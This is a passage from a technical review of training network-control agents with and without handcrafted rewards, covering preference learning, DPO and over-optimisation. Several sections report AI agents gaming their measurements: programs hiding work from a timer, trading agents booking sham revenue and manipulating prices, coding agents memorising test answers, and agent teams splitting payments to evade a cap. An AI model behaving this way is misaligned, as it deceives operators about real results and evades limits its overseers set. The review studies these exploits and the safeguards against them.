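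A handcrafted reward that uses the same measurements has the same gaps, so removing the reward neither creates nor closes them. In ReDSI, the Reflector might detect the problem because the record includes the amount of dropped data, but it would have to treat that data as important even though the official violation count excludes it.

### Agents that exploited a measurement

Agents have exploited gaps like these in other systems. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes a simulated motorway where a trained agent controls some cars and the rest behave like human drivers. The designers wanted short journeys, but trained the agent on the average speed of all cars. The agent parked its car on the slip road. Motorway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rose, while the cars on the slip road waited indefinitely. Average journey time might not have exposed this either,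 because the waiting cars would be left out if it covered only completed journeys.

A clearer case of work falling outside the measuring window comes from graphics processor programming. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from ReDSI's, trained a language model to write faster programs, rewarding it for speedup over a reference program. The timer started and stopped on the processor's main stream, or queue of work. Some generated programs moved their work to other streams, so the timer stopped before that work had finished. Of 250 programs, 82 did this, producing an overall speedup of 18 times that was entirely artificial.

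Other programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read the result, after the timer had stopped. The researchers found that instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this, so they made the timer wait for every stream and for a finished result before stopping. The final system's average speedup was 3.12 times and its median was 1.42 times. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for such programs, also reports agents hiding work from the timer.

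Language-model agents can also find these gaps without any training on the indicator. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), agents ran six firms in a simulated coffee trade. In one experiment, the prompts told the two roasting firms to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or lose their role. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and one of four models ran the other. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, each firm sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 of revenue, although the exchange created nothing of value.

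The team then replaced the revenue target with a profit target. Two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other 1 kg of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each booked its sale as profit immediately, but the coffee it had bought would count as a cost only when it sold or used that coffee, and neither agent planned to do so within the 30 days. One agent turned down orders from shops because filling them would have used up the expensive kilogram.

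To close this gap, Sugiura and colleagues revalued each firm's stock at market prices on the last day. Across the four pairings, the number of runs with inflated trades fell from six of 12 to one. But the two GPT-6 Astra agents started manipulating the market price. They stopped selling their better coffee to shops before the end, then sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept.

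The trading partner also mattered, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every inflated trade. The prompt made these agents' survival depend on a single number and let them choose the method, which is much stronger pressure than an ordinary operator's request. CUDA-L1 is closer to training a control agent because its exploit emerged from repeatedly optimising a measured result.

### Does a shorter horizon help?

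Several of these schemes need an early action whose benefit comes later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether shortening the agent's optimisation horizon (the number of future steps whose rewards it tries to increase) would prevent such schemes.

In one simulation, an agent pushes boxes on a grid and earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the run when it detects the first box going in. An agent with a long enough horizon learns to block the camera with one box and then push both in. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so an agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to do it.

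It has no reason to approach the hole either, since that also pays off later. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) therefore adds a second reward to each action, based on an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The agent maximises

$$r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Long-term planning comes from the overseer, so the agent learns only plans that the overseer expects to work. With accurate approval, it pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone. With very inaccurate approval, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but there was still a range of horizons that worked without the exploit.

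The approval must not depend on what happened after the action. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewrite. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewrite, while MONA prevented this. When the researchers then based approval for each rewrite on the result of passing it to a fixed copy of the decision-maker, the hints returned.

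ReDSI resembles this last arrangement. KTO adjusts one decision at a time and never adds up future rewards, but the Reflector labels each decision using the record of what followed. An action that improves the later record for a bad reason can therefore get a good label. Li and colleagues could reduce this risk by having the Reflector judge each decision only from the record up to that point, but it would then lose the benefit of hindsight.

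Shortening the horizon without adding approval would make slicing worse, because the cut at step 120 looks good to an agent that considers only that step. A short horizon removes the incentive to set up a scheme, but it also removes the incentive to avoid delayed harm. It doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as letting packets drop. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it can prevent an agent from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. They suggest better monitoring first.

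### Safeguards

A hard constraint has to apply over the same window as the goal it protects. In *EAIR* (2026), teams of language-model agents could pay compensation to a customer. Each agent could approve up to $20 by itself, and the cap for the quarter was $40. The teams broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of these they did it through several payments of $20 or less. A program that checked the running total before every payment would have prevented these overruns.

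The same check would work for reallocations, because the network can block bandwidth changes once the agent has used up its allowance. It can't block violations directly, because they result from earlier actions and from traffic that nobody controls. The operator can only restrict the actions that make violations likely, for example by setting a minimum bandwidth for each slice. An agent could also meet a limit on violations by exploiting a gap in their definition. Under the March definition, it could do this by losing packets.

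Constraints in a prompt are easier to add but less reliable. When Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence to the revenue prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on sales without economic substance, the inflated trades stopped in all six runs. But *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that in travel planning, longer tasks and unreliable tools made agents break more of their constraints, and that compliance fell more for users' explicit requirements than for common-sense ones.

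An effective constraint doesn't supply a missing objective. The coffee agents' prompt made revenue their only goal, and after the warning or the ban they pursued it honestly by selling real goods below cost. The first roaster's average result went from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065 with the warning and a loss of $3,896 with the ban.

Another safeguard is to withhold some indicators from training and use them only to check the result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 programming tasks. The coding agents could run tests of individual features without limit, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones, and one "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised answers.

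The gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it must be due to agents that weren't capable enough to pass the hidden tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation. Hidden tests are useful to an operator either way, because someone who saw only the visible scores would miss both problems.

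*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) uses a check that is closer to network control. Language-model agents repair faults in running software, and hidden tests begin after they stop. For 180 seconds, the tests measure the success rate, delays and errors under fresh traffic. They also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and check that the agent hasn't damaged protected data or changed anything outside its task. An agent can't pass by emptying a queue or turning traffic away. Missing measurements count as failure, so an agent gains nothing by suppressing them. The best agent passed 64.3% of the time, and some failures were repairs that worked when the agent declared success but failed afterwards.

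For slicing, an operator could train the agent on efficiency, violations and reallocations, and check it on dropped data, the delay of the slowest 1% of packets and the results for each group of users. These withheld indicators would reveal a starved slice or a neglected group, but they remain useful only while they are kept out of training. If engineers retrain the agent after every failed check and keep whichever version passes, they are selecting agents on the withheld indicators too.

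Using several window lengths would help with harm that falls just after a window ends. An operator could measure the same indicator over 30 seconds, 15 minutes and a day, and overlap the windows so that one ends in the middle of another. There would then be no moment when the future stops counting for the agent. The operator could also penalize each window for what it leaves behind, such as packets still in the queue. This is equivalent to revaluing the coffee firms' stock, and the operator would need to calculate the penalty with the same care.

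Longer windows make credit assignment harder, and a longer optimisation horizon gives the agent more scope for multi-step exploits. The operator can train the controller on short windows and withhold longer ones as checks, with an automatic return to the previous policy if a check fails. Lu and colleagues list runtime monitoring and this kind of rollback among the requirements for learned controllers in live networks, where measurements often arrive late and in aggregate. A long-window check would detect harm only after users had felt it, so the operator would still need to limit the agent's actions in the meantime.

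## Does dropping the reward scale better when feedback is sparse or expensive?

A training method scales well if a new site or a harder task adds little cost. Li and colleagues argue that handcrafted rewards scale badly, because engineers have to tune them by trial and error and may have to do so again for each network. The case for training without a reward rests on four premises:

- Operators already collect the indicators.
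- A new site needs no new tuning.
- The agent can reuse one recorded run many times.
- A pretrained judge supplies knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

The premise about pretrained knowledge has the best support, but an agent can have that knowledge and keep its reward.

### Sparse feedback and expensive feedback

Feedback is sparse if it rarely provides information. Suppose an operator labels a window good if it has no violations, and each step has a 1% chance of a violation. About 90% of 10-step windows and 49% of 70-step windows are good, but only 5% of 300-step windows are. A label on a 70-step window can provide a full bit of information, compared with 0.45 bits for 10 steps and 0.28 for 300, because a label that is nearly always the same provides little information.

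Feedback is expensive if each measurement or label requires money, time or risk. Expensive feedback isn't always sparse, since a test rig can give informative feedback many times a second even though every minute of testing is expensive. Feedback from a simulated puzzle game can be sparse but almost free.

Labels that record only success mark every failed run as bad, so replacing a reward with them doesn't make feedback less sparse. The agent needs a signal that separates near misses from hopeless attempts, such as a count of faults or a measure of progress. *Event2Reward* (2026) addresses sparse feedback with a better reward. A person spends about a minute per task marking events in five imperfect recordings of a robot, and a model learns a reward for progress from them. In a single run with each reward, a real robot learning to insert a plug reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes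 with the progress reward and about 45 minutes with a reward for success alone.

When labels are expensive, the agent can ask for fewer of them. One comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps a range of plausible reward models and asks about the pair of recordings whose comparison should narrow that range the most. It avoids pairs with an obvious winner and pairs so evenly matched that the answer would be random.

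Zhou and Biyik learned rewards for simulated walking, hand and maze tasks using 60 questions about 50-step segments. Policies trained on these rewards did as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward. A person would need about four minutes to answer 60 questions, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured. But Zhou and Biyik generated most of their answers from the true reward, and the policies learned from large stores of existing recordings, so only the labels were scarce.

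### Are the indicators and the tuning free?

The indicators require no extra measurement only if the operator already records them often enough. ReDSI's agent needs measurements every 100 milliseconds, so a single 15-minute report would cover 9,000 of its decisions. An operator with only 15-minute reports would have to measure more often, and a handcrafted reward could use those measurements just as well. In the slicing experiment, the handcrafted reward used the same three indicators that Li and colleagues used to judge ReDSI.

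Part of tuning a reward is setting priorities, such as how many reallocations are worth making to avoid one violation. An engineer can reuse the reward formula across sites that share the same priorities. When priorities differ between sites, the engineer has to adjust the formula, but ReDSI's Reflector needs new instructions too.

Other tuning is meant to make the algorithm learn. ReDSI also has settings of this kind, including how many new outputs to sample for each rejected decision and how strongly KTO keeps the Actor close to its earlier behaviour. An experiment at one simulated site can't show whether the same settings would suit other networks.

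### 300 steps against 480,000

The strongest evidence for dropping the reward is how much less interaction ReDSI needed. It adapted on one run of 300 steps, while DQN, PPO and SAC each trained for 80 rounds of 20 runs, or 480,000 steps. At 100 milliseconds a step, that is 30 seconds of network time against 13 hours and 20 minutes. On a live network, the risk of poor service would matter more than the training time, because an untrained reinforcement learning agent could serve customers badly for much of that time.

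The ratio of 1,600 to 1 counts only steps in the network. The other costs are distributed very differently:

| Cost | ReDSI | DQN, PPO and SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before training | Two pretrained language models | None |
| Judging | DeepSeek-R1 grades 300 decisions, with the full record as input each time | A formula gives one number per step |
| Training | Six rounds of sampling and KTO on a 4-billion-parameter model | Updates based on 480,000 steps |
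| Each decision in use | A comment, a number and an analysis | An action directly from the policy network |

Pretraining costs far more than everything else in the table, but the language models' developers paid for it once for all users, so an operator can mostly leave it out of a budget. It is still a necessary part of explaining why ReDSI learns from so few steps.

The compute needed for grading grows quickly with the length of the record, because the whole record is processed for every decision. If each step takes up 200 tokens, the record of 300 steps is 60,000 tokens long, and processing it once per decision comes to 18 million tokens. Doubling the length of the run doubles both the number of decisions and the length of the record, so the total rises to 72 million. Caching the record between decisions would reduce the compute, but grading long windows this way would still require a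 lot of it.

Running the Actor soon takes more outputs than training it. At ten decisions a second, the Actor writes 864,000 outputs a day. In training, it writes 300 for the original run, plus 720 if the Reflector rejects 30 decisions and the system samples each one four times in each of the six rounds.

The Actor also has to finish each output within 100 milliseconds, and a similar model took about 0.4 seconds to write a short policy. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoided this delay in *Grounding large language models as generalizable policies in network control*. Their system, Trailblazer, feeds network measurements into a language model as numbers and replaces its text output with a layer that produces the action directly. They built it for the video app Douyin, where the controller that sets sending rates must respond within 100 milliseconds. A model with 0.5 billion parameters handled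 a batch of 64 requests in 37 milliseconds and was about as accurate as a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 682 milliseconds.

Even the small model fell behind when too many requests arrived at once. Trailblazer therefore sends requests with good network conditions to a simple rule and only the difficult ones to the language model. At a peak of 2,000 requests, with a fifth of them in poor conditions, this cut the average delay from 345 to 61 milliseconds and raised the error by about 2.5%. ReDSI could use both ideas, but without text output, its Actor would lose the written comments that help it adapt during a run.

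Most of the 1,600-fold saving seems to come from starting with Qwen3-4B, since Reflexion reached 98.5% of ReDSI's return from the same 300 steps without any fine-tuning. The saving therefore doesn't measure the effect of dropping the reward.

A fair comparison would give every agent the same measurements, history, starting model and amount of tuning. The most direct version would train two copies of the Actor on the same 300 decisions, one with the Reflector's labels and the other with labels calculated from the handcrafted reward. Any difference would then come from how the decisions were labeled. It would also help to test all the methods at several budgets, because an agent that leads after 300 steps may not lead after 30,000. These tests could measure budgets in money as well as steps and count a late decision as a failure.

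### What a longer window gains and loses

A longer window averages out more noise, but it leaves the agent with fewer labels and with more actions behind each one. Suppose one bandwidth setting improves an indicator by 1 unit per step compared with another, while random traffic gives each reading a standard deviation of 10. An hour of 100-millisecond steps provides $N = 36{,}000$ readings. For windows of $n$ steps:

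| Window (steps) | Windows per hour | Noise in a window's average | Chance that comparing two windows picks the better setting | Error in the estimated effect if the setting changes at random every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 10 | 53% | 0.1 |
| 25 | 1,440 | 2 | 64% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 360 | 1 | 76% | 1.1 |
| 400 | 90 | 0.5 | 92% | 2.1 |

The noise is $10/\sqrt{n}$. The comparison in the fourth column assumes that each window uses one setting throughout. Longer windows make the comparison much more reliable, so they suit an operator who pays for each one.

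The last column, $20\sqrt{n/N}$, shows the credit assignment problem. If the agent switches between settings at random, each setting takes up about half of every long window, so the totals hardly depend on the setting. With 400-step windows, the error is twice the effect.

The agent can avoid this loss by keeping one setting for a whole window and switching only between windows. The error is then about 0.1 for every window length. This fits the finding by Du, Mannor and colleagues that the number of segments hardly matters when the feedback is a sum. But an agent that never switches within a window can't learn when to switch, for example whether to add bandwidth as soon as a queue starts to grow.

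The table also assumes that noise is independent from one step to the next, which is optimistic for network traffic. For the 20 on-off devices in ReDSI's simulator, total traffic has a standard deviation of about 1.1 Mbit/s. Averaging over a 300-step run reduces this only to about 0.7, because neighbouring steps carry almost the same traffic. If the steps were independent, it would fall to 0.06. Averaging over 15 minutes reduces it to 0.14.

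Reusing ReDSI's 30-second record therefore can't provide information about traffic the record didn't capture. DQN and SAC also store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so reuse isn't unique to reward-free training.

### Learning quickly with a reward

Reward-based learning can also be fast enough for real equipment. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained an agent to control a cylinder in a tabletop water channel. The agent changes how fast the cylinder spins to increase or reduce drag, the force of the water pushing the cylinder downstream. The flow is chaotic and hard to simulate, so they did all the training in the channel.

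The reward was the change in drag since the start of the run, with the sign reversed when the goal was to reduce drag. The learning algorithm, DreamerV3, ran with its default settings. It learns a model of the system and trains the agent inside that model. Each agent had 60 one-minute runs, or 108,000 steps in total, plus a minute before each run for the water to settle.

The best simple spinning patterns that the researchers had selected, based on decades of earlier experiments, increased drag by 26.6% or reduced it by 29.7%. Over ten repeats of the training, the results were:

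| Goal | With a live map of the flow | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | +25.5% ± 0.9 | +1.8% ± 4.3 |
| Reduce drag | −32.4% ± 1.6 | −31.4% ± 2.1 |

Without the map, no agent learned to increase drag, probably because drag usually falls at first when the cylinder spins, even if it rises later. This initial fall occurred in 94% of the analysed runs. An agent trying to increase drag therefore gets worse rewards when it starts doing the right thing. The feedback was not sparse or noisy enough to explain the failure, and adding a sensor fixed the problem without changing how the run was scored.

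This experiment is good evidence that training with a reward need not take an impractical amount of interaction. It provides less evidence about how much work it takes to design a reward, because drag is a single indicator with no weights to choose. The hour of training per agent also excludes preparation and repeats, and the whole series of experiments took hundreds of hours.

Other hardware experiments have been similarly quick. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites a four-legged robot that learned to walk forward in 20 minutes. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), a soft robot learned to balance within a single episode, even when the researchers damaged half of its actuators midway.

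DQN, PPO and SAC, the algorithms in the slicing experiment, do not learn a model of the network, so a fair test of ReDSI should include one that does. Lu and colleagues note that model-based algorithms can need far less interaction, but that errors in a model of traffic or radio signals can build up as the agent plans further ahead.

### Pretrained knowledge without dropping the reward

Trailblazer provides some of the clearest evidence that pretraining helps with control. Wu and colleagues used rewards to train it on two simulated tasks, choosing video quality and scheduling jobs on a computing cluster. Performance fell significantly when they trained the same model from random parameters instead of pretrained ones. It also fell when they kept the pretrained parameters fixed during training, so the model needed both general knowledge from pretraining and training on the task.

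Another way to use this knowledge is to have a language model read the manuals before training starts. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes a method for doing this in factories and chemical plants, called LCAE. An ordinary agent has to learn by experiment which measurements each valve affects, in which direction and after how long. In LCAE, a language model extracts these relations from the plant's documents. One such relation might be that opening a steam valve raises the temperature in a tank after two to five minutes.

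During operation, a small numerical network compares these entries with recent measurements and gives each relation a strength between 0 and 2. A relation with no recent evidence keeps the neutral value of 1. The agent uses the strengths to choose actions and, during training, to estimate their long-term value. The reward is unchanged, and the language model causes no delay because it never runs while the plant is operating.

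LCAE would remove some of the trial and error but keep the reward. Zong and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test and have no results yet. They state that each plant would still need its own reward, controller and training. They also propose useful controls, such as shuffling the extracted relations. If the agent learned just as fast with shuffled relations, the documents would not be helping.

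Some network slicing studies report measured improvements with agents that keep the reward. *X-RIC* (2026) added demonstrations to reward-based training. The reward rose three times as fast as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and training converged about 75% faster. *CoSlice* (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026) uses a language model to adjust how much weight each slice's agent gives to service quality and to saving radio capacity. The language model works in a slow control loop, while small agents trained on numerical costs make the fast decisions. *CoSlice* had fewer and less severe breaches of service agreements than the other learning methods tested.

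### Does a trained agent work at another site?

Li and colleagues tested ReDSI in a single simulated network, and there seems to be no published test of whether an agent trained this way works at a second site without retraining. The agent learns to choose particular numbers of resource blocks, and a choice that suits one cell, such as six blocks, may be wrong for a cell with more users or weaker signals.

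Reward-based slicing agents can have this problem too. In *Intent-based Radio Scheduler for RAN Slicing* (2025), neither the proposed agent nor the agents it was compared with could handle network scenarios missing from their training. For a new scenario, the paper recommends retraining an agent already trained on 200 others.

There is better evidence of transfer in traffic light control, though most of it comes from controllers trained with rewards. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) trained a controller on roads in Qinzhou, China, and moved it to a simulation of Lianyungang without further training. Average delay was only 2.4% higher than with a controller trained in Lianyungang. The transferred controller uses only local traffic measurements and sets the balance between two existing control rules, so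 little of what it learns depends on one city's layout.

*SelectLight* (2026) tested controllers trained on the Lianyungang network on another network, Jiading, and vice versa. Its controller did 8.1% worse in one direction and 2.7% worse in the other than one trained on the target network, while the next-best method did 16.1% and 29.4% worse. That method may perform just as well on the network where it was trained, so an operator can't use a controller's performance there to predict how well it will transfer.

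Controllers that use language models can also transfer when trained with rewards. *OracleTSC* (2026) trained a language model with a reward from the traffic simulator and reused it at a different junction without retraining. *LATS* (2026) used a language model to assist reinforcement learning agents, which also worked on a road network they had not trained on.

*EvoSignal* (2026) is closer to learning from indicators. A language model repeatedly rewrites a traffic-light program, and the search favours programs with shorter travel times and queues. Two finished programs, reused on other road networks without further tuning, each ranked in the top three against 12 other controllers on every measure in all five scenarios, although the advantage was less consistent in heavier traffic. The search still needed weights for travel time and queue length.

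Claims of successful transfer also depend on the baseline. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) compared its programs with the neural networks they were derived from after moving both to new sites. The researchers point out that the networks may get worse after the move, so beating them does not show that a program controls the new site well.

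The largest test on a live network was at Douyin, where Trailblazer and the company's existing controller each served more than 150,000 users across over 100 cities for three weeks. Trailblazer reduced the rate of video stalls by 0.92% overall and by up to 10.3% for the users furthest from the servers, without region-specific tuning. For this task, Wu and colleagues trained the model to predict the capacity of simulated connections instead of training it on a reward, and the simulator supplied the correct answer for every example. A network-slicing operator has no correct allocations to train on and would have to rely on a judge that may be wrong.

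## What happens when the preference scores are wrong?

Preference scores can mislead a control agent in four ways:

- Random noise: the judge sometimes picks the worse window by accident.
- Wrong priorities: the judge consistently gives too little weight to something that matters, such as late packets.
- A poor model of the labels: the training method assumes that the labels arose in a way they did not, or that the policy can represent preferences it can't.
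- Uneven coverage: the data compare some actions often and others hardly at all.

Random noise does the least harm. Suppose window A beats window B in 88% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 2 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge then randomly gives the opposite answer in 20% of comparisons, A's win rate falls to 73% and the gap to about 1. A still ranks first, and more comparisons make that ranking more certain. A judge with the wrong priorities does more harm, because collecting more comparisons increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

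### Windows too similar to rank

People make more mistakes when comparing two windows that are nearly equal. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare videos of simulated robots. The answers matched the true reward less often as the difference in reward between two videos shrank.

Many algorithms make this worse by training several reward networks and requesting preferences for the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most. Suppose the networks' estimates of the gap between two windows are off by 1 in either direction. If the windows are equally good, the estimates are −1 and +1, and the networks give the first window a 27% or a 73% chance of winning. If the true gap is 4, the estimates are 3 and 5, and the chances are 95% and 99%. The predictions differ far more for the equal pair, even though the errors are the same size, so the algorithm selects that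 pair. The traffic-light system in an earlier section chose its pairs this way, which may partly explain why its language model did not pick a winner in 44% of cases.

S-EPOA (Skill-Enhanced Preference Optimization Algorithm) looks for pairs that are both informative and easy to tell apart. The agent first practises without a reward until it has a varied set of skills, such as different ways of moving. The algorithm estimates the return $R(z)$ of each skill $z$ under the current learned reward, and asks about the pair with the highest value of

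$$\big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\big(1 + \text{Var}(P)\big)$$

where $\text{Var}(P)$ measures the networks' disagreement and both terms are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but equally good skills scores 2, while a pair at 0.6 on both terms scores 2.56.

Mu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong preferences with a scripted judge that answered at random whenever the returns of two runs were too close. At the highest error setting, the share of pairs this judge could tell apart rose from 24% to 46% for a two-legged runner, but only from 25% to 29% for a four-legged one. Their method, S-EPOA, learned better than the methods it was compared with in most environments, even though the judge still answered more than half of its questions at random.

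The method has drawbacks for an operator. The agent needs a period of free practice, which isn't possible on a live network, and a poor early reward will give wrong estimates of which skills differ. Because the method avoids close pairs, it also leaves close decisions unsettled, such as whether the penalty for a violation should be 0.3 or 0.4 points.

### Records from several policies

A judge's answer can also depend on which policy produced the window. Suppose an old bandwidth controller takes three steps to correct a bad cut, while a newer one takes one. An engineer might dislike windows in which the old controller makes a cut but like windows in which the new one makes the same cut. If the records don't identify the controller, the training data will contain opposite labels for the same action in the same traffic, and the training method will treat the difference as random noise.

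Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, call this likelihood mismatch. An earlier method, contrastive preference learning, scores each action as if the best policy had chosen everything that followed. Cho and colleagues instead use the negative of the regret, which is the return lost by not following the best policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi^*}(s) = \alpha\left[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s, a)\right]$$

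Here $Q^\pi$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, the policy that produced the record, and $V^{\pi^*}$ is the expected return of the best policy. Both include a bonus for varied behaviour, scaled by $\alpha$. $\bar D$ sums the differences between the two policies in the states that follow, giving later differences less weight. Training therefore moves the agent towards both the actions recorded in a preferred window and the later behaviour of the controller that produced it.

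The team tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using records from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. With one comparison per window, it beat contrastive preference learning on all six tasks. On picking objects from a bin, it succeeded 83.8% of the time, against 18.0%. Compared with P-IQL, which fits a reward first, policy labels gave clearly better results on three tasks, similar results on two, and a lower success rate on opening a door (34.3% against 44.1%).

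The test favoured the new method because a trained agent generated the labels from estimated regret, and the method assumes that preferences are based on regret. People may judge windows differently. The method also requires knowledge of the policy behind each window. When Cho and colleagues withheld this information and treated every recorded action as one the policy was certain to take, performance fell only slightly on records from a single source but substantially on mixed records. An operator can easily avoid that problem by storing the controller's version and its action probabilities with each window.

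### How correct preferences can lower the reward

Training can fail even when every preference is right. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) traces one such failure to the derivation of DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. The derivation assumes that the policy can set the probability of each action in each situation independently. A neural network can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of situations and actions.

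Their example has three actions with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable number, $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}}$$

At $\theta = 0$, each action has probability one-third and the average reward is 1. A positive $\theta$ makes action 1 more likely than action 2, and a negative $\theta$ makes it less likely.

DPO's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an action's probability. For this policy, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a shared constant, and no value of $\theta$ makes them match 1, 2 and 0. DPO can therefore only approximate these values, and it fits the most frequent comparisons best.

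Suppose almost all the data compare actions 1 and 3. Action 1 wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1, so DPO sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1. The implicit rewards are then about 1, −1 and 0, which puts the best action last. The average true reward becomes

$$\frac{e^{\theta} + 2e^{-\theta}}{1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}}$$

This is below 1 for every positive $\theta$, because $e^{-\theta} < 1$ makes the numerator smaller than the denominator. Training has therefore made the policy worse than it was at the start.

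The imbalance doesn't have to be extreme. Let $n_{13}$ be the number of comparisons between actions 1 and 3, and so on. The slope of the DPO loss at $\theta = 0$ shows that training moves in the wrong direction whenever

$$n_{13} > 2\,n_{12} + 1.65\,n_{23}$$

The table below shows the results with 1,000 comparisons of actions 1 and 3, 100 of each other pair, and $\beta = 1$. The last column shows the result of learning the three rewards accurately and then optimising the same one-parameter policy with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point.

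| | True reward | Before training | After DPO | After fitting a reward first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| Action 2 | 2 | 33% | 21% | 66% |
| Action 3 | 0 | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.42 |

Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not help DPO. A separate reward model can give each action its own value, so with enough data even the less frequent comparisons establish the right ranking. Equal numbers of each comparison would have moved DPO in the right direction here, but in general the right balance depends on rewards that are still unknown.

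### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the data. For a preferred response and a rejected one, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(a^+) - \hat r_\theta(a^-) + \delta^+ - \delta^-\big)$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. Unrestricted corrections could explain all the preferences by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. A second term in the loss therefore penalises corrections that would change which policy is best.

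In the three-action example, this means that actions 1 and 2 must have the same correction. The policy can only trade one of these actions for the other, so raising both rewards equally gives it no reason to move. Setting the correction for action 3 to 0, the corrected rewards match the true ones if

$$\beta\theta + \delta = 1, \qquad -\beta\theta + \delta = 2$$

The solution is $\delta = 1.5$ and $\beta\theta = -0.5$. Training now favours action 2, and because the fit is exact for all three pairs, the counts no longer affect the solution. With $\beta = 1$, the average reward rises to 1.20. It stays below 1.42 because the derivation is accurate only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point.

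The team tested AuxDPO on language models. Before preference training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After training on general preference data, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered the model's score in five of the ten subjects listed, including law and history, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten. When the training data came from the benchmark itself, the model scored 46.6% on held-out questions with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

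Nobody seems to have tested the repair on a control agent. The repair also assumes that the comparisons reflect the right reward, so if the judge is biased, it would reproduce that bias more faithfully. KTO, the method ReDSI uses, is built on the same log-ratio as DPO, but Gopalan and colleagues' proofs cover only DPO.

### Optimising a learned score too far

A learned score can be accurate for the behaviour in its training data but badly wrong for other behaviour. As the agent searches for higher scores, it increasingly finds behaviour whose score is too high. The best measurements of this over-optimisation come from research on language models, not control.

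*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from a 2023 result by Leo Gao and colleagues. They found that as a policy moves away from its starting point, its true reward at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. Past some point, the true reward stalls or falls, although the learned score keeps rising. Later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

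Aouad and colleagues asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. If $K$ is the smaller term, more comparisons can't raise this limit. If the data term is smaller, further optimisation can't raise it and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $K$ roughly in line with $\log(pM)$.

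The limit rises very slowly with data. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

To test the formula, the researchers treated the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They used it to compare pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate its preferences. On 128 new prompts, each small model selected the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the large model scored that answer.

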